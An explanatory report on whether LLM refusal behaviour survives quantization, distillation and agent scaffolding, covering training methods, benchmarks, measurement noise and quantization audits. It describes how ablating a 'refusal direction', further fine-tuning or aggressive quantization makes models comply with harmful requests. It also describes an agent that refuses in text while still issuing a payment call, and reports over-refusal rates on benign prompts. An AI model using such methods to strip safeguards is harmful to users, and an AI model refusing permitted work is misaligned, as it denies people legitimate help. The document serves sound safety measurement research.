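# Do refusal behaviours survive quantization, distillation and agent scaffolding?

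## What is refusal training, and what changes before a model reaches its users?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further to answer requests. Part of this training, called refusal training, teaches the model to decline some requests, such as those for weapon instructions or help with fraud. Before release, the developer usually tests the finished model by sending it harmful requests in an ordinary chat format and counting how many it declines.

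Many people then use something other than what the developer tested. One person downloads a copy with its weights (the billions of numbers set during training) rounded so that the file fits on a laptop. Another uses a smaller model trained to imitate the large one. A company connects the original model to its e-mail and payment systems and lets it take actions there. The developer's test covered none of these cases, so its result may not hold for them.

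We call each form in which a model reaches users a surface. A surface consists of the weights and their precision, the text format, the standing instructions, the tools, and the software and interface around the model.

### How a model learns to refuse

According to Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, a model gets its general knowledge from pretraining on large collections of text, but post-training largely determines whether and when it refuses. The developers of the open model OLMo 3 7B released its intermediate versions, so outsiders can see the effect of each stage. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, sent 436 harmful requests to each version and had another language model judge the answers. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests. The figure was 3.0% after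 supervised training, 5.3% after preference training and 3.9% after reinforcement learning.

Nearly all of the drop came in the first stage. Later changes are hard to interpret because two runs of the same supervised version gave 3.0% and 3.9%. On a second, larger set of requests, however, the unsafe share rose from 4.8% after supervised training to 9.8% at the end, so later stages can undo some of the improvement. The 61% of the pretrained model's responses that contained no harmful help should not be counted as refusals, since a continuation that wanders off the subject also contains none.

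Supervised training shows the model a request with a good reply, and the model learns to produce that reply. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes one such set of 10,000 records, half from collections of safety prompts and half from general sources such as everyday instructions and school mathematics. The model that writes the sample replies must refuse the safety prompts clearly and point to a legitimate alternative, and must answer the rest helpfully and concretely. The general half is included because a model could score perfectly on harmful requests by declining everything.

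Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. For a harmful request, the better reply is normally the refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies and a grader scores them, so the model learns from a prompt only when the scores differ. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), for example, the Qwen team had a small model, Qwen3-4B, generate eight replies to each harmful prompt, then discarded every prompt for which all eight were safe or all eight were unsafe.

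A more recent method trains the model to reason about a written policy before it answers. OpenAI calls this deliberative alignment and used it for its o1 and o3 models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the steps. The developers attach the relevant policy to a prompt and tell a reasoning model to consult it. They record its reasoning and answer, then use a judge model, which can also read the policy, to filter out unsafe answers. They train on the remaining reasoning and answers but leave the policy out of the prompt, so the model has to recall it unaided. Reinforcement learning follows. *STAR-1* (2025) offers an open version, with one written policy for each of eight categories of harm.

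OpenAI has since moved away from a strict yes-or-no boundary, and one of its own examples shows why. Two prompts asked o3 for the same technical figures for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one with slightly blunter wording. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues changed the reward to

r = h × s,

where s scores from 0 to 1 how well the reply keeps to the policy and h scores from 0 to 1 how helpful it is. A reply that clearly breaks the policy earns nothing however useful it may be, and a bare "no" earns little. The model can answer fully, give only general guidance, or decline with a reason and some alternatives. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a similar turn in post-training research more widely. This makes measurement harder: a cautious partial answer is neither a refusal nor harmful help, so a newer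 model's refusal rate can fall while its replies become safer.

All of these methods change which words the model is likely to produce next. None of them adds a separate component that inspects requests and blocks them, although a product may add such a filter from outside. Because refusal is a learned output, further training can weaken it even when nobody intends harm. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports this effect in two chat models trained further on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers. On 520 harmful instructions, the share of harmful replies rose from 0.8% to 20.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0% to 5.2% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. The researchers scored replies by searching for keywords, which is crude, but the increase for GPT-3.5 Turbo is too large to attribute to the scoring.

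Copying weights can also transfer refusals from one model to another. Zong and colleagues copied the feed-forward weights from a safety-trained model into a model with the same architecture but no safety training. The resulting model refused 27 of 30 harmful instructions that the first model had refused and the second had answered. It also refused 11 of 30 harmless prompts. Refusal behaviour is stored in a model's weights along with the rest of its behaviour, so anything that alters those weights may alter refusals too.

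### Measures and benchmarks

Papers on refusal often report three rates. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, and it means little unless the reader knows whether those requests were harmful or benign. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that the model carries out. Many papers call this the "attack success rate", even when nobody used an attack. The over-refusal rate is the share of benign requests that the model declines, often because they resemble harmful ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) measures refusal as the fraction of harmful prompts refused and over-refusal as the fraction of benign prompts refused.

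Most of the evidence on refusal comes from a handful of public test sets:

- AdvBench, from 2023, contains the 520 harmful instructions mentioned above.
- *HarmBench* (2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them textual and 110 multimodal.
- SORRY-Bench contains 440 unsafe instructions, ten for each of 44 topics. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, also reworded each one in 20 ways, partly because every AdvBench prompt is a command.
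- XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, contains 250 safe prompts that look dangerous ("How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?") and 200 unsafe ones for contrast.
- WildJailbreak's test set contains 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts in adversarial wording. A good model refuses the former and answers the latter, as *Olmo 3* (2025) explains.
- *AgentHarm* (2024) contains 110 malicious tasks for models with tools, plus 330 variants, across 11 categories of harm. Each task needs two to eight tools, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026).

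The scores rest on slightly different definitions. Xie and colleagues count a reply as compliance whenever it gives substantial help, even if it opens with "I'm sorry, I cannot help with this". Röttger and colleagues would call that reply a partial refusal. *Olmo 3* treats refusal accuracy as one minus the attack success rate, which works only if every reply is either a refusal or a successful attack. The small reasoning model VibeThinker-3B often produced neither, because it ran on without reaching a final answer. On one benchmark, Latif and colleagues found harmful help in 18.3% of the answers it did finish. Counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered that to 11.7% without any more refusals, so a change that breaks a model can appear to make it safer.

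A model's score on harmful requests also needs to be reported with its refusal rate on benign ones. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) found that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B complied with none of 200 English HarmBench requests but refused 31.8% of benign prompts built on the same sentence templates in up to 60 languages. Google's Gemma-4-31B complied with 6.5% of the harmful requests and refused only 3.2% of the benign ones. The benign refusal rates may be too high, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "benign" labels they checked, but the gap between the two models is far too wide for that to explain all of it.

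### The refusal direction

Some researchers look for refusal inside the model instead of in its replies. As text passes through the model's layers, each layer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, called an activation. One can record the activations for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, always at the same layer and the same position in the text, and take the difference between the two averages:

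r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

Here μ is the mean activation over each set, and the division scales the result to unit length. The resulting vector r is the refusal direction, an idea from Arditi and colleagues (2024), who studied 13 open chat models. Removing the direction from an activation x, by computing x − (x·r)r, led the models to answer harmful requests. Adding a multiple of it, by computing x + αr, led them to refuse harmless ones.

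The choice of prompts affects what the difference above measures. In a well-trained model, harmful requests and refused requests are mostly the same, so the difference mixes recognizing harm with declining to help. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) therefore averages over refused and answered prompts. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) compute a harm direction from harmful and benign requests, and a separate refusal direction from harmful requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered. The separation is useful because Zhao and colleagues, whose work *Minionese* (2026) recounts, found that some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) suppress the refusal while the internal signal of harm stays in place.

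Later work also found more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimization instead of averaging. They found cones of directions, each defined by a set of basis vectors for which any combination with non-negative weights controls refusal. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. In one model, the typical cosine similarity between these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. But adding any of the 11 produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing benign ones. The single direction is therefore a workable measure of refusal but an incomplete description of it, and a copy of a model could keep that direction intact and still refuse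 less.

### One request on four surfaces

Suppose a user asks for an invoice for work that nobody did, and wants it paid.

The first surface is the chat model that the developer tested. It runs at full precision, with the developer's chat template (the control tokens that mark who is speaking) and perhaps a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). In this setup, the model declines the benchmark's requests, and the benchmark records refusals.

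Next, the same request goes to a copy on a laptop. Someone has quantized this copy, rounding each weight to fit in about 4 bits instead of 16. This changes the weights without further training. The context often changes too, because the program that runs the copy may supply a different template or drop the system prompt. A change in context alone can greatly affect how often a model refuses. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2 fully refused 38% of their safe prompts with its original system prompt and 14% without it, using the same weights.

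The third surface uses a distilled student model. Distillation trains a student to imitate a teacher's outputs or output probabilities, so the training itself is different here. The student is usually a smaller network, and its weights don't come from the teacher. How it handles the invoice depends on the model it started from and on what the teacher's examples contained.

The last surface is an agent with a payment tool. Its weights may be identical to those the developer tested, but its context now includes descriptions of tools and instructions to use them. The surrounding software, or scaffold, carries out any tool call, which is structured output that specifies an action. Rodríguez and colleagues point out that refusal in this setting also requires the model not to produce the executable action. If the agent apologizes but still issues the payment call, the scaffold will carry out the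 payment despite the refusal in the text.

Four things can change between testing and use: the model's weights, training, context and surrounding software. Real products often change several at once, and even careful studies do not always separate them. Latif and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with and without visible reasoning, but ran the two smaller sizes at 16-bit precision and the two larger ones as 4-bit copies. Each comparison within a size is fair, but a difference between sizes could come from either size or precision.

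### Keeping refusals and inheriting them

Distillation raises two separate questions. The first is whether a student that starts as a chat model and already refuses keeps its own refusals through the new training. Answering this requires comparing the student before and after that training. The second is whether the student acquires the teacher's refusals, which requires comparing it with the teacher and with a similar student whose training examples lacked those refusals.

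Testing only the finished student cannot settle either question. In the audit by Latif and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a student of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, gave unsafe answers to 58.2% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 5.7% for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model of similar size. This gap does not show that distillation destroyed refusals, because the chat model was not the student's starting point. The student may have rarely refused before distillation, and the teacher's examples may have included few refusals.

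Developers can also deliberately pass refusals on to a student model. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes students that learn from a teacher's written reasoning about safety policies. It finds that larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training prompts, so the choice of teacher affects what the student can learn. Alternatively, developers can give the student separate safety training after distillation. RealSafe-R1-7B, the donor in one of the weight-copying experiments by Zong and colleagues, is a distilled DeepSeek student that was later trained on about 15,000 safety examples. Its refusals are therefore not evidence that distillation preserved or transmitted refusal behaviour.

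## How much does a refusal rate move through chance and scoring alone?

To find out whether refusals survive a change, a tester sends the same requests to two versions of a model and compares how often each refuses. The rates may differ because one version is less willing to refuse. They may also differ because a model can answer the same request differently on a second attempt, and because the method of labelling replies makes mistakes. A reported change deserves attention only if it is larger than chance and labelling errors would produce.

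### Churn and shift

In an invented example, a tester sends 500 harmful requests to an original model and to a compressed copy, and labels each reply as refusal or compliance. The labels differ on 45 requests, so the churn, the share of requests whose label differs, is 45/500, or 9%.

Churn doesn't show which way the labels changed. The net change in harmful compliance is called the shift. If 25 refusals became compliance and 20 compliant replies became refusals, harmful compliance rises by 5 requests, a shift of 1 percentage point. If 40 refusals became compliance and 5 compliant replies became refusals, it rises by 35 requests, a shift of 7 points. Churn is 9% in both cases, but only the second gives much reason to think that the copy refuses less.

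*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that, in a control test with factual questions, one scaffold changed the classification of 30.9% of items but moved the overall score by only 0.8 points.

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, asks whether chance could explain the split. It uses only the 45 changed prompts, because the other 455 carry no information about direction. If the compression had no net effect, each changed label would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. For b changes one way and c the other, the exact two-sided p-value is

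p = 2 × P(X ≤ min(b, c)), where X follows a binomial distribution with b + c tosses and probability ½.

A split of 25 to 20 gives a p-value of about 0.55, so chance could easily explain it. A split of 40 to 5 gives a p-value below one in ten million. Pairing adds a lot of power here. If refusals fell from 80% to 73% and the tester treated the replies as two unrelated samples of 500, the same 7-point drop would give a p-value of about 0.009.

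A small study can miss a real shift, so a high p-value does not show that nothing changed. Gringras therefore set a margin of 2 points in advance and called two set-ups equivalent only if the data ruled out a larger difference.

### Seeds, temperature and batches

To generate text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks a token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, also called greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures it picks less probable tokens more often, and the result depends on the seed, the number that starts the random number generator.

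In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how much refusals vary with random seed and temperature. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters were given 876 harmful requests, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 replies as refusal, partial help or compliance. The share of requests that received more than one label ranged from 18.4% for Gemma 3 12B to 27.7% for Qwen3 8B.

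A request counts as unstable here if even one of its 20 replies gets a different label, so the unstable share grows with the number of attempts and does not measure churn between two versions. Many of the changes were between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average unstable share across the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

With five seeds at temperature 0, an average of 7.8% of requests received more than one label, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1. Topic mattered even more than temperature. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed, and 89.3% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. How much a benchmark's results vary by chance therefore depends on its mix of topics.

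Even at temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical text across all five seeds for only 17.6% of requests, and Llama 3.1 8B for 73.4%. The likely cause is that servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round each sum, so a different order can give a slightly different total.

Such tiny differences change the model's choice only when the top two tokens are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) compares 32,640 token choices by the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B when inputs were processed alone and in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 of the choices, all among the 4.3% of cases in which the top two tokens' scores differed by less than 0.05. One changed token can still affect the rest of the reply, because the model continues from it.

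Batching seems to have little effect on refusals. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Automatic scoring suggested that batching changed 0.51% of safety labels but only 0.14% of labels on ordinary capability questions. A reviewer then read 63 of the flagged cases and found a real change in behaviour in only 17. Most of the rest were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal counted as a change. The corrected rate was about 0.16%. A larger test with 15 models found no general tendency for safety labels to change more often than capability labels.

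Testers can also remove this source of noise, so that any remaining difference comes from the change under study. Some serving software offers batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines whose results do not depend on the batch. When Kadadekar reran 55 of the sensitive prompts, 22 labels changed with the standard software and none with these kernels. *Exact on Paper* (2026) reports that, with such kernels, restarting the server or changing features that should not affect the output did not alter the text of any of 3,380 graded test answers.

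### A change that should not matter

Even with repeatable software, a very small change to the weights can alter many replies. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured this with 8-bit copies of three small chat models. The usual check compares the probabilities that the copy and the 16-bit original assign to the original's own replies, in this case to 200 harmless prompts. By that check the copies were nearly indistinguishable from the originals, with the log-probability per token changing by at most 0.002.

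Kaya then sent each version 562 harmful requests with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already written, so the model had to either continue or back out. Decoding was greedy. Repeating 100 of the replies with the same weights gave identical text every time in the two models that Kaya checked, so the software itself added no noise. The 8-bit copies gave these results:

| Model | Replies identical to the original's | Churn | Shift in harmful replies |
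|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8% | 9.6% | +0.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 10.1% | −1.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 7% | 3.0% | −1.2 points |

None of the shifts was significant. Up to a tenth of the labels changed, but the changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. Labels probably change more often here than in ordinary chat, because a forced opening leaves many replies close to the boundary between complying and refusing.

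Random sampling changed more labels than 8-bit rounding did. At temperature 0.7, two runs of the same original weights disagreed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. An original and its 4-bit copy disagreed on 18.1% and 19.4%, only 3.0 and 0.5 percentage points more. If a paper reports only how many answers "flipped" after compression, most of those flips may therefore come from random sampling.

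Shifts can also be misleading if a researcher runs enough tests. On average, one in twenty tests of a change with no effect will give a p-value below 0.05. Another 8-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B, made with different software, complied with jailbreak prompts 2.8 percentage points less often than the original (p = 0.027). After Kaya corrected for the four comparisons in that group, p rose to 0.11. Choosing the most striking of a set of initial results causes a similar problem. A 10-point rise in compliance for 4-bit Qwen3-4B on 200 prompts shrank to 3.8 points on 400 new ones.

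### Keywords, judges and human labels

The simplest way to score replies is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", as the original AdvBench evaluation did, according to *HarmBench*. This is fast but misses refusals that are worded differently. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compares scoring methods on 200 replies from 32 models, using labels from two human annotators. A list of 31 phrases missed 41 of the 94 refusals and labelled 77.5% of all replies correctly. A judge model trained for SORRY-Bench reached 90.0%, about the rate at which the two humans agreed.

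The gap is sometimes smaller. On replies to XSTest, Joad and colleagues found that phrase matching agreed with human labels 90.0% of the time, compared with 96.3% for WildGuard, a judge model. The accuracy of phrase matching depends on how a model words its refusals, which is a serious weakness in comparisons. If a student model or an agent refuses as often as before but in new words, phrase matching will record a drop in refusals.

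An earlier version of Gringras's study scored refusals with keywords, and the October 2026 version uses Gemini 3 Flash as a judge. Across 11,622 replies, the two methods had a kappa of only 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. For example, DeepSeek's refusal boundary appeared to soften by 14.2 points under keyword scoring, but moved 3.6 points in the opposite direction under the judge. Only a drop in over-refusal was similar under both methods, at 15.3 points with keywords and 13.7 with the judge.

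Judges are better than keywords, but they are also biased. Kaya labelled 800 replies by hand without seeing which version had produced them. The judge, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, marked 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies as harmful, while Kaya marked 38.3%. The judge rarely marked a harmless reply as harmful, so nearly all of the gap came from harmful replies that it missed.

Other judges err in the opposite direction. *SARSteer* (2025) reports a check of 500 replies from audio-language models in which the judge called 43 safe replies unsafe and only three unsafe replies safe. A judge can also mistake answers for refusals. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), which studies questions about cultural knowledge, had people reread 500 replies that a judge had labelled as refusals, and 27.2% of them contained a substantive answer. Some judges are also inconsistent. Larsen's gave mixed labels to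 9 of 154 sets of word-for-word identical replies from Qwen 2.5 7B.

Much of Kaya's gap involved truncated replies. The test stopped each reply after 128 tokens, and 85% of the replies from 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B reached that limit. Many opened like a refusal and were cut off at about the point where they began to comply. The judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if it contained harmful content, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly started to deliver it. They disagreed on 27.9% of truncated replies and 12.9% of complete ones. Both readings are defensible, but they give different sizes for the 4-bit copy's rise in harmful replies, which was 6.2 points by the judge and 19.4 by the human labels.

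*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides the most pessimistic evidence on judges. It compares four judges with 6,642 human labels on replies to harmful requests, most of which were sent as jailbreak attacks. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. However, the sample contained only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so it left out the plain refusals that are easy to label. The result is therefore a reason to doubt judges' scores in jailbreak studies, but it is little evidence about their accuracy on ordinary refusals. The paper also found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so adding a second judge can't replace human labels.

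An imperfect judge can still support a fair comparison if its errors stay the same. Suppose a model complies with a share p of harmful requests. The judge catches a share t of the compliant replies and wrongly flags a share f of the others. The measured rate is then

m = t × p + f × (1 − p).

If the share of compliant replies the judge catches (t) and the share of other replies it wrongly flags (f) are the same for both versions, the measured shift is the true shift multiplied by (t − f). A reasonable judge therefore makes the shift look smaller but keeps its direction. If the judge's error rates differ between versions, it can measure a shift where there is none. In a hypothetical case, both versions comply with 20% of requests and the judge catches 90% of the compliant replies. If it wrongly flags 5% of the first version's other replies and 15% of the second's, the measured compliance rates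 are 22% and 30%.

McNemar's test does not protect against this, because the errors push labels in one direction. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) warns that judges' error rates can vary between models and perhaps with the length of replies. Compressing a model, distilling it or putting it inside an agent is likely to change both.

### What makes a reported change credible

A reported change in refusals is more credible if the researchers:

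- sent the same prompts to both versions and counted the label changes in each direction
- measured the background with a rerun or another change that should not matter, using the same sampling settings
- checked the scoring against human labels on replies from both versions
- used the same length limit throughout and reported broken or unfinished replies separately
- corrected for the number of tests, or found the change again on new prompts

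## Does quantization weaken refusal?

Quantization can weaken refusal, but the number of bits alone does not determine whether it will. Models quantized to 8 bits per weight refuse about as often as the originals in nearly every test. At 4 bits, many models change little, some comply with far more harmful requests, and a few refuse more than before. Refusal weakens more often at 2 or 3 bits, where replies also tend to get worse in other ways. Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

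### How rounding works

A model's weights normally take up 16 bits each. Quantizing them to 4 bits leaves only 16 possible values, so the software divides the weights into small groups and gives each group its own 16 evenly spaced levels.

Suppose a group contains six weights, from −0.42 to 0.48. (Real groups often contain 32 to 128.) Sixteen levels have 15 gaps between them, so the distance between neighbouring levels, called the scale, is

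s = (0.48 + 0.42) / 15 = 0.06.

For each weight w, the software stores the number of the nearest level:

q = round((w + 0.42) / 0.06).

When the model runs, the program recovers an approximate weight by computing −0.42 + 0.06 × q.

| Original weight | Stored code | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | 0 |
| −0.16 | 4 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| 0.02 | 7 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| 0.11 | 9 | 0.12 | +0.01 |
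| 0.25 | 11 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| 0.48 | 15 | 0.48 | 0 |

The error is at most half the scale, or 0.03 here. Using 8 bits gives 256 levels and lowers this maximum to about 0.002. Using 2 bits gives four levels and raises it to 0.15, which is larger than two of the six weights.

One unusually large weight increases the errors for its whole group. If the last weight were 1.38 instead of 0.48, the scale would double to 0.12, and the weights 0.02 and 0.11 would both become 0.06.

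The copy must also store each group's scale and lowest level. If these take 16 bits each and 64 weights share them, they add 32/64 = 0.5 bits per weight, so a "4-bit" copy uses 4.5 bits per weight. With groups of 32 weights it uses 5, so two copies with the same label can differ noticeably in size.

### How the methods differ

The procedure above is round-to-nearest, the simplest method. It treats all weights in a group alike, although some errors matter more than others. A layer multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the products, so an error of 0.02 in a weight changes the sum by 0.02 if the input is 1, but by 0.2 if the input is 10.

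Some methods therefore run a sample of text, called calibration text, through the model to see which inputs are large. Kapelinski and Kreutz, in *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal*, describe the two best-known ones:

- AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) finds the inputs that respond most strongly to the calibration text and scales up the matching weights before rounding. Doubling a weight and halving its input leaves their product unchanged. If the scale of the group stays the same, the rounding error then counts only half as much.
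- GPTQ works through the model one layer at a time. After rounding a weight, it adjusts the weights that it has not yet rounded so that they cancel some of the error.

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. Its k-quant formats set each block's scale from the weights alone, so they need no calibration text. They also give some parts of the model more bits than others. The number in each format's name is the approximate number of bits per weight. Q4_K_M uses a little over 4, and Q2_K a little over 2. Another common format, NF4, spaces its 16 levels unevenly, with more near zero, where most weights lie.

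All of these methods compress a finished model. Quantization-aware training instead simulates the rounding during training, so the model learns weights that still work after rounding. This can preserve accuracy, but further training can weaken refusals by itself, so a change in refusal could come from the training, the rounding or both.

### An audit of 51 model-format combinations

An early study, *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024), tested eight aspects of trustworthiness in compressed large models. It found moderate quantization largely harmless, according to *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026).

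The strongest evidence that quantization weakens refusal comes from *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026). Companies often check that a compressed model still gives good answers and assume that its refusals have survived too. Kadadekar tested that assumption on six models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters (two sizes of Llama 3.2, two sizes of Qwen2.5, Phi-2 and Mistral 7B). Each came in several GGUF formats, and most also came in 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions. This gave 51 combinations of model and format, six of which served as baselines for the other 45.

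For each combination, Kadadekar used 735 prompts to measure quality on tasks such as summarization, question answering and writing code. BERTScore compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer, ROUGE-L measures how much of the reference's wording appears in the same order, and a third score measures coherence. Another 468 prompts tested safety, including AdvBench requests, jailbreak prompts, and tests of truthfulness and bias. Kadadekar scored refusals both by keyword and with a judge model, Gemma 3 12B.

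Kadadekar then looked for copies whose quality had fallen by no more than 2 points while refusals had fallen by at least 10. Nine copies met both conditions:

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
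| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

A company that checked only answer quality could have approved all nine. Seven of them used AWQ or GPTQ, although these two methods accounted for only 11 of the 45 comparisons. The losses are too large to be explained by chance. Every refusal change in the table is a multiple of 1/220, so each rate was probably measured on 220 prompts. If so, even the smallest loss is a net drop of 27 refusals.

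The GGUF copies did much better. The next table gives the largest change in refusal, in either direction, that the judge found in each format. It also shows how many copies Kadadekar rejected after combining the direct safety tests with the judge's results.

| Format | Copies compared | Largest judged change (points) | Copies rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.60 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.82 | 0 |
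| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.73 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.73 | 1 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.18 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.36 | 3 |
| AWQ | 5 | 56.82 | 4 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 51.36 | 5 |

One of the six Q4_K_M copies failed, although none of their judged refusal rates changed by more than 2.73 points, so something other than judged refusal must have caused the failure. Kadadekar therefore recommends checking each model at Q4_K_M and treats Q5_K_M as the lowest precision that performed well throughout, though not as a guarantee.

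The audit has three weaknesses. The first is that the refusal losses in the list of nine come from keyword matching, which can be badly wrong. For the Q4_K_M copy of Mistral 7B, the keyword and judge refusal rates differed by 65 points. The Q3_K_S copy of Llama 3.2 1B lost 13.6 points by keyword matching, but the judge found no change above 8.2 points in any Q3_K_S copy, so this copy would not have met the 10-point threshold by the judge's figures. The largest AWQ and GPTQ losses don't rest on keyword matching alone, because the judge also found changes of more than 50 points. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 labels, but no humans labelled the replies.

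Second, rounding adds errors to a model's weights, so it should not improve answers by 8 points, as it appeared to do in two copies of Llama 3.2 1B. Kadadekar ran the GGUF copies in llama.cpp and the AWQ and GPTQ copies in other software. A difference in the chat template or system prompt could have affected both the answers and the refusals.

Kadadekar worked alone and made all 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies, so a fault in the quantization process could have affected many of them. Other researchers' copies of the same models are therefore an important check.

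### Eight bits

Few tests of 8-bit quantization have found any loss of refusals. The judged refusal rates of Kadadekar's Q8_0 copies changed by at most 2.6 points, and Kaya found no significant shift in any 8-bit copy after correcting for the number of tests. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) tested five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 450 harmful medical requests and concluded that 8-bit GPTQ was safe for all five.

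Abbas and colleagues tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, using an 8-bit quantization method called LLM.int8(). The only significant change was in SmolLM2-1.7B, whose refusal rate on AdvBench instructions rose by 10.2 percentage points. Replies also depend on batching with this method, so batching could explain some of that change.

### Four bits

The largest drops in refusal that Kadadekar measured do not appear in other 4-bit copies of the same models. In Kadadekar's tests, the refusal rate of Llama 3.2 1B fell by more than 60 points in the AWQ and GPTQ copies. When Abbas and colleagues compressed the same model to 4 bits with NF4, the share of AdvBench instructions it refused fell by only 0.4 points.

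Results for Llama 3.2 3B differ even with the same quantization methods. In Kadadekar's tests, refusal fell by 23 points with AWQ and 21 points with GPTQ. Kaya made AWQ and GPTQ copies with different software and sent them 400 jailbreak prompts. Harmful compliance rose by 1.0 point with AWQ, well within the range of chance, and fell by 5.2 points with GPTQ. Kadadekar and Kaya used different prompts, so the comparison is not exact, but knowing that a copy of this model uses 4-bit AWQ is not enough to predict the effect on refusal.

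A broader test gives further reason to doubt that AWQ generally destroys refusal. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models from six families at 16 bits, with 8-bit GPTQ and with 4-bit AWQ. They ran each version at six temperatures and had six judge models label the roughly 322,000 replies. In seven of the nine models, the 4-bit version complied with harmful requests no more often than the original did. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, which was the least safe before quantization. Its harmful compliance rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

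Temperature mattered more for consistency. In the more vulnerable models, the rate at which decisions flipped reached 53.0% at temperature 1, even where average compliance changed only modestly. The combined effect of quantization and high temperature was mostly smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

The SmolLM family also did badly in the tests by Abbas and colleagues, who used NF4 instead of AWQ. Non-refusals rose significantly in four of their eight models and fell significantly in none. Three of the four were SmolLM2 models, with increases of 4.0, 9.8 and 18.5 points, and the fourth was Gemma-3-1B, with an increase of 6.2 points. The rates for the other four models, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and TinyLlama families, changed by no more than 1.2 points. Since SmolLM models lost refusals under two different methods, the models themselves are probably part of the cause.

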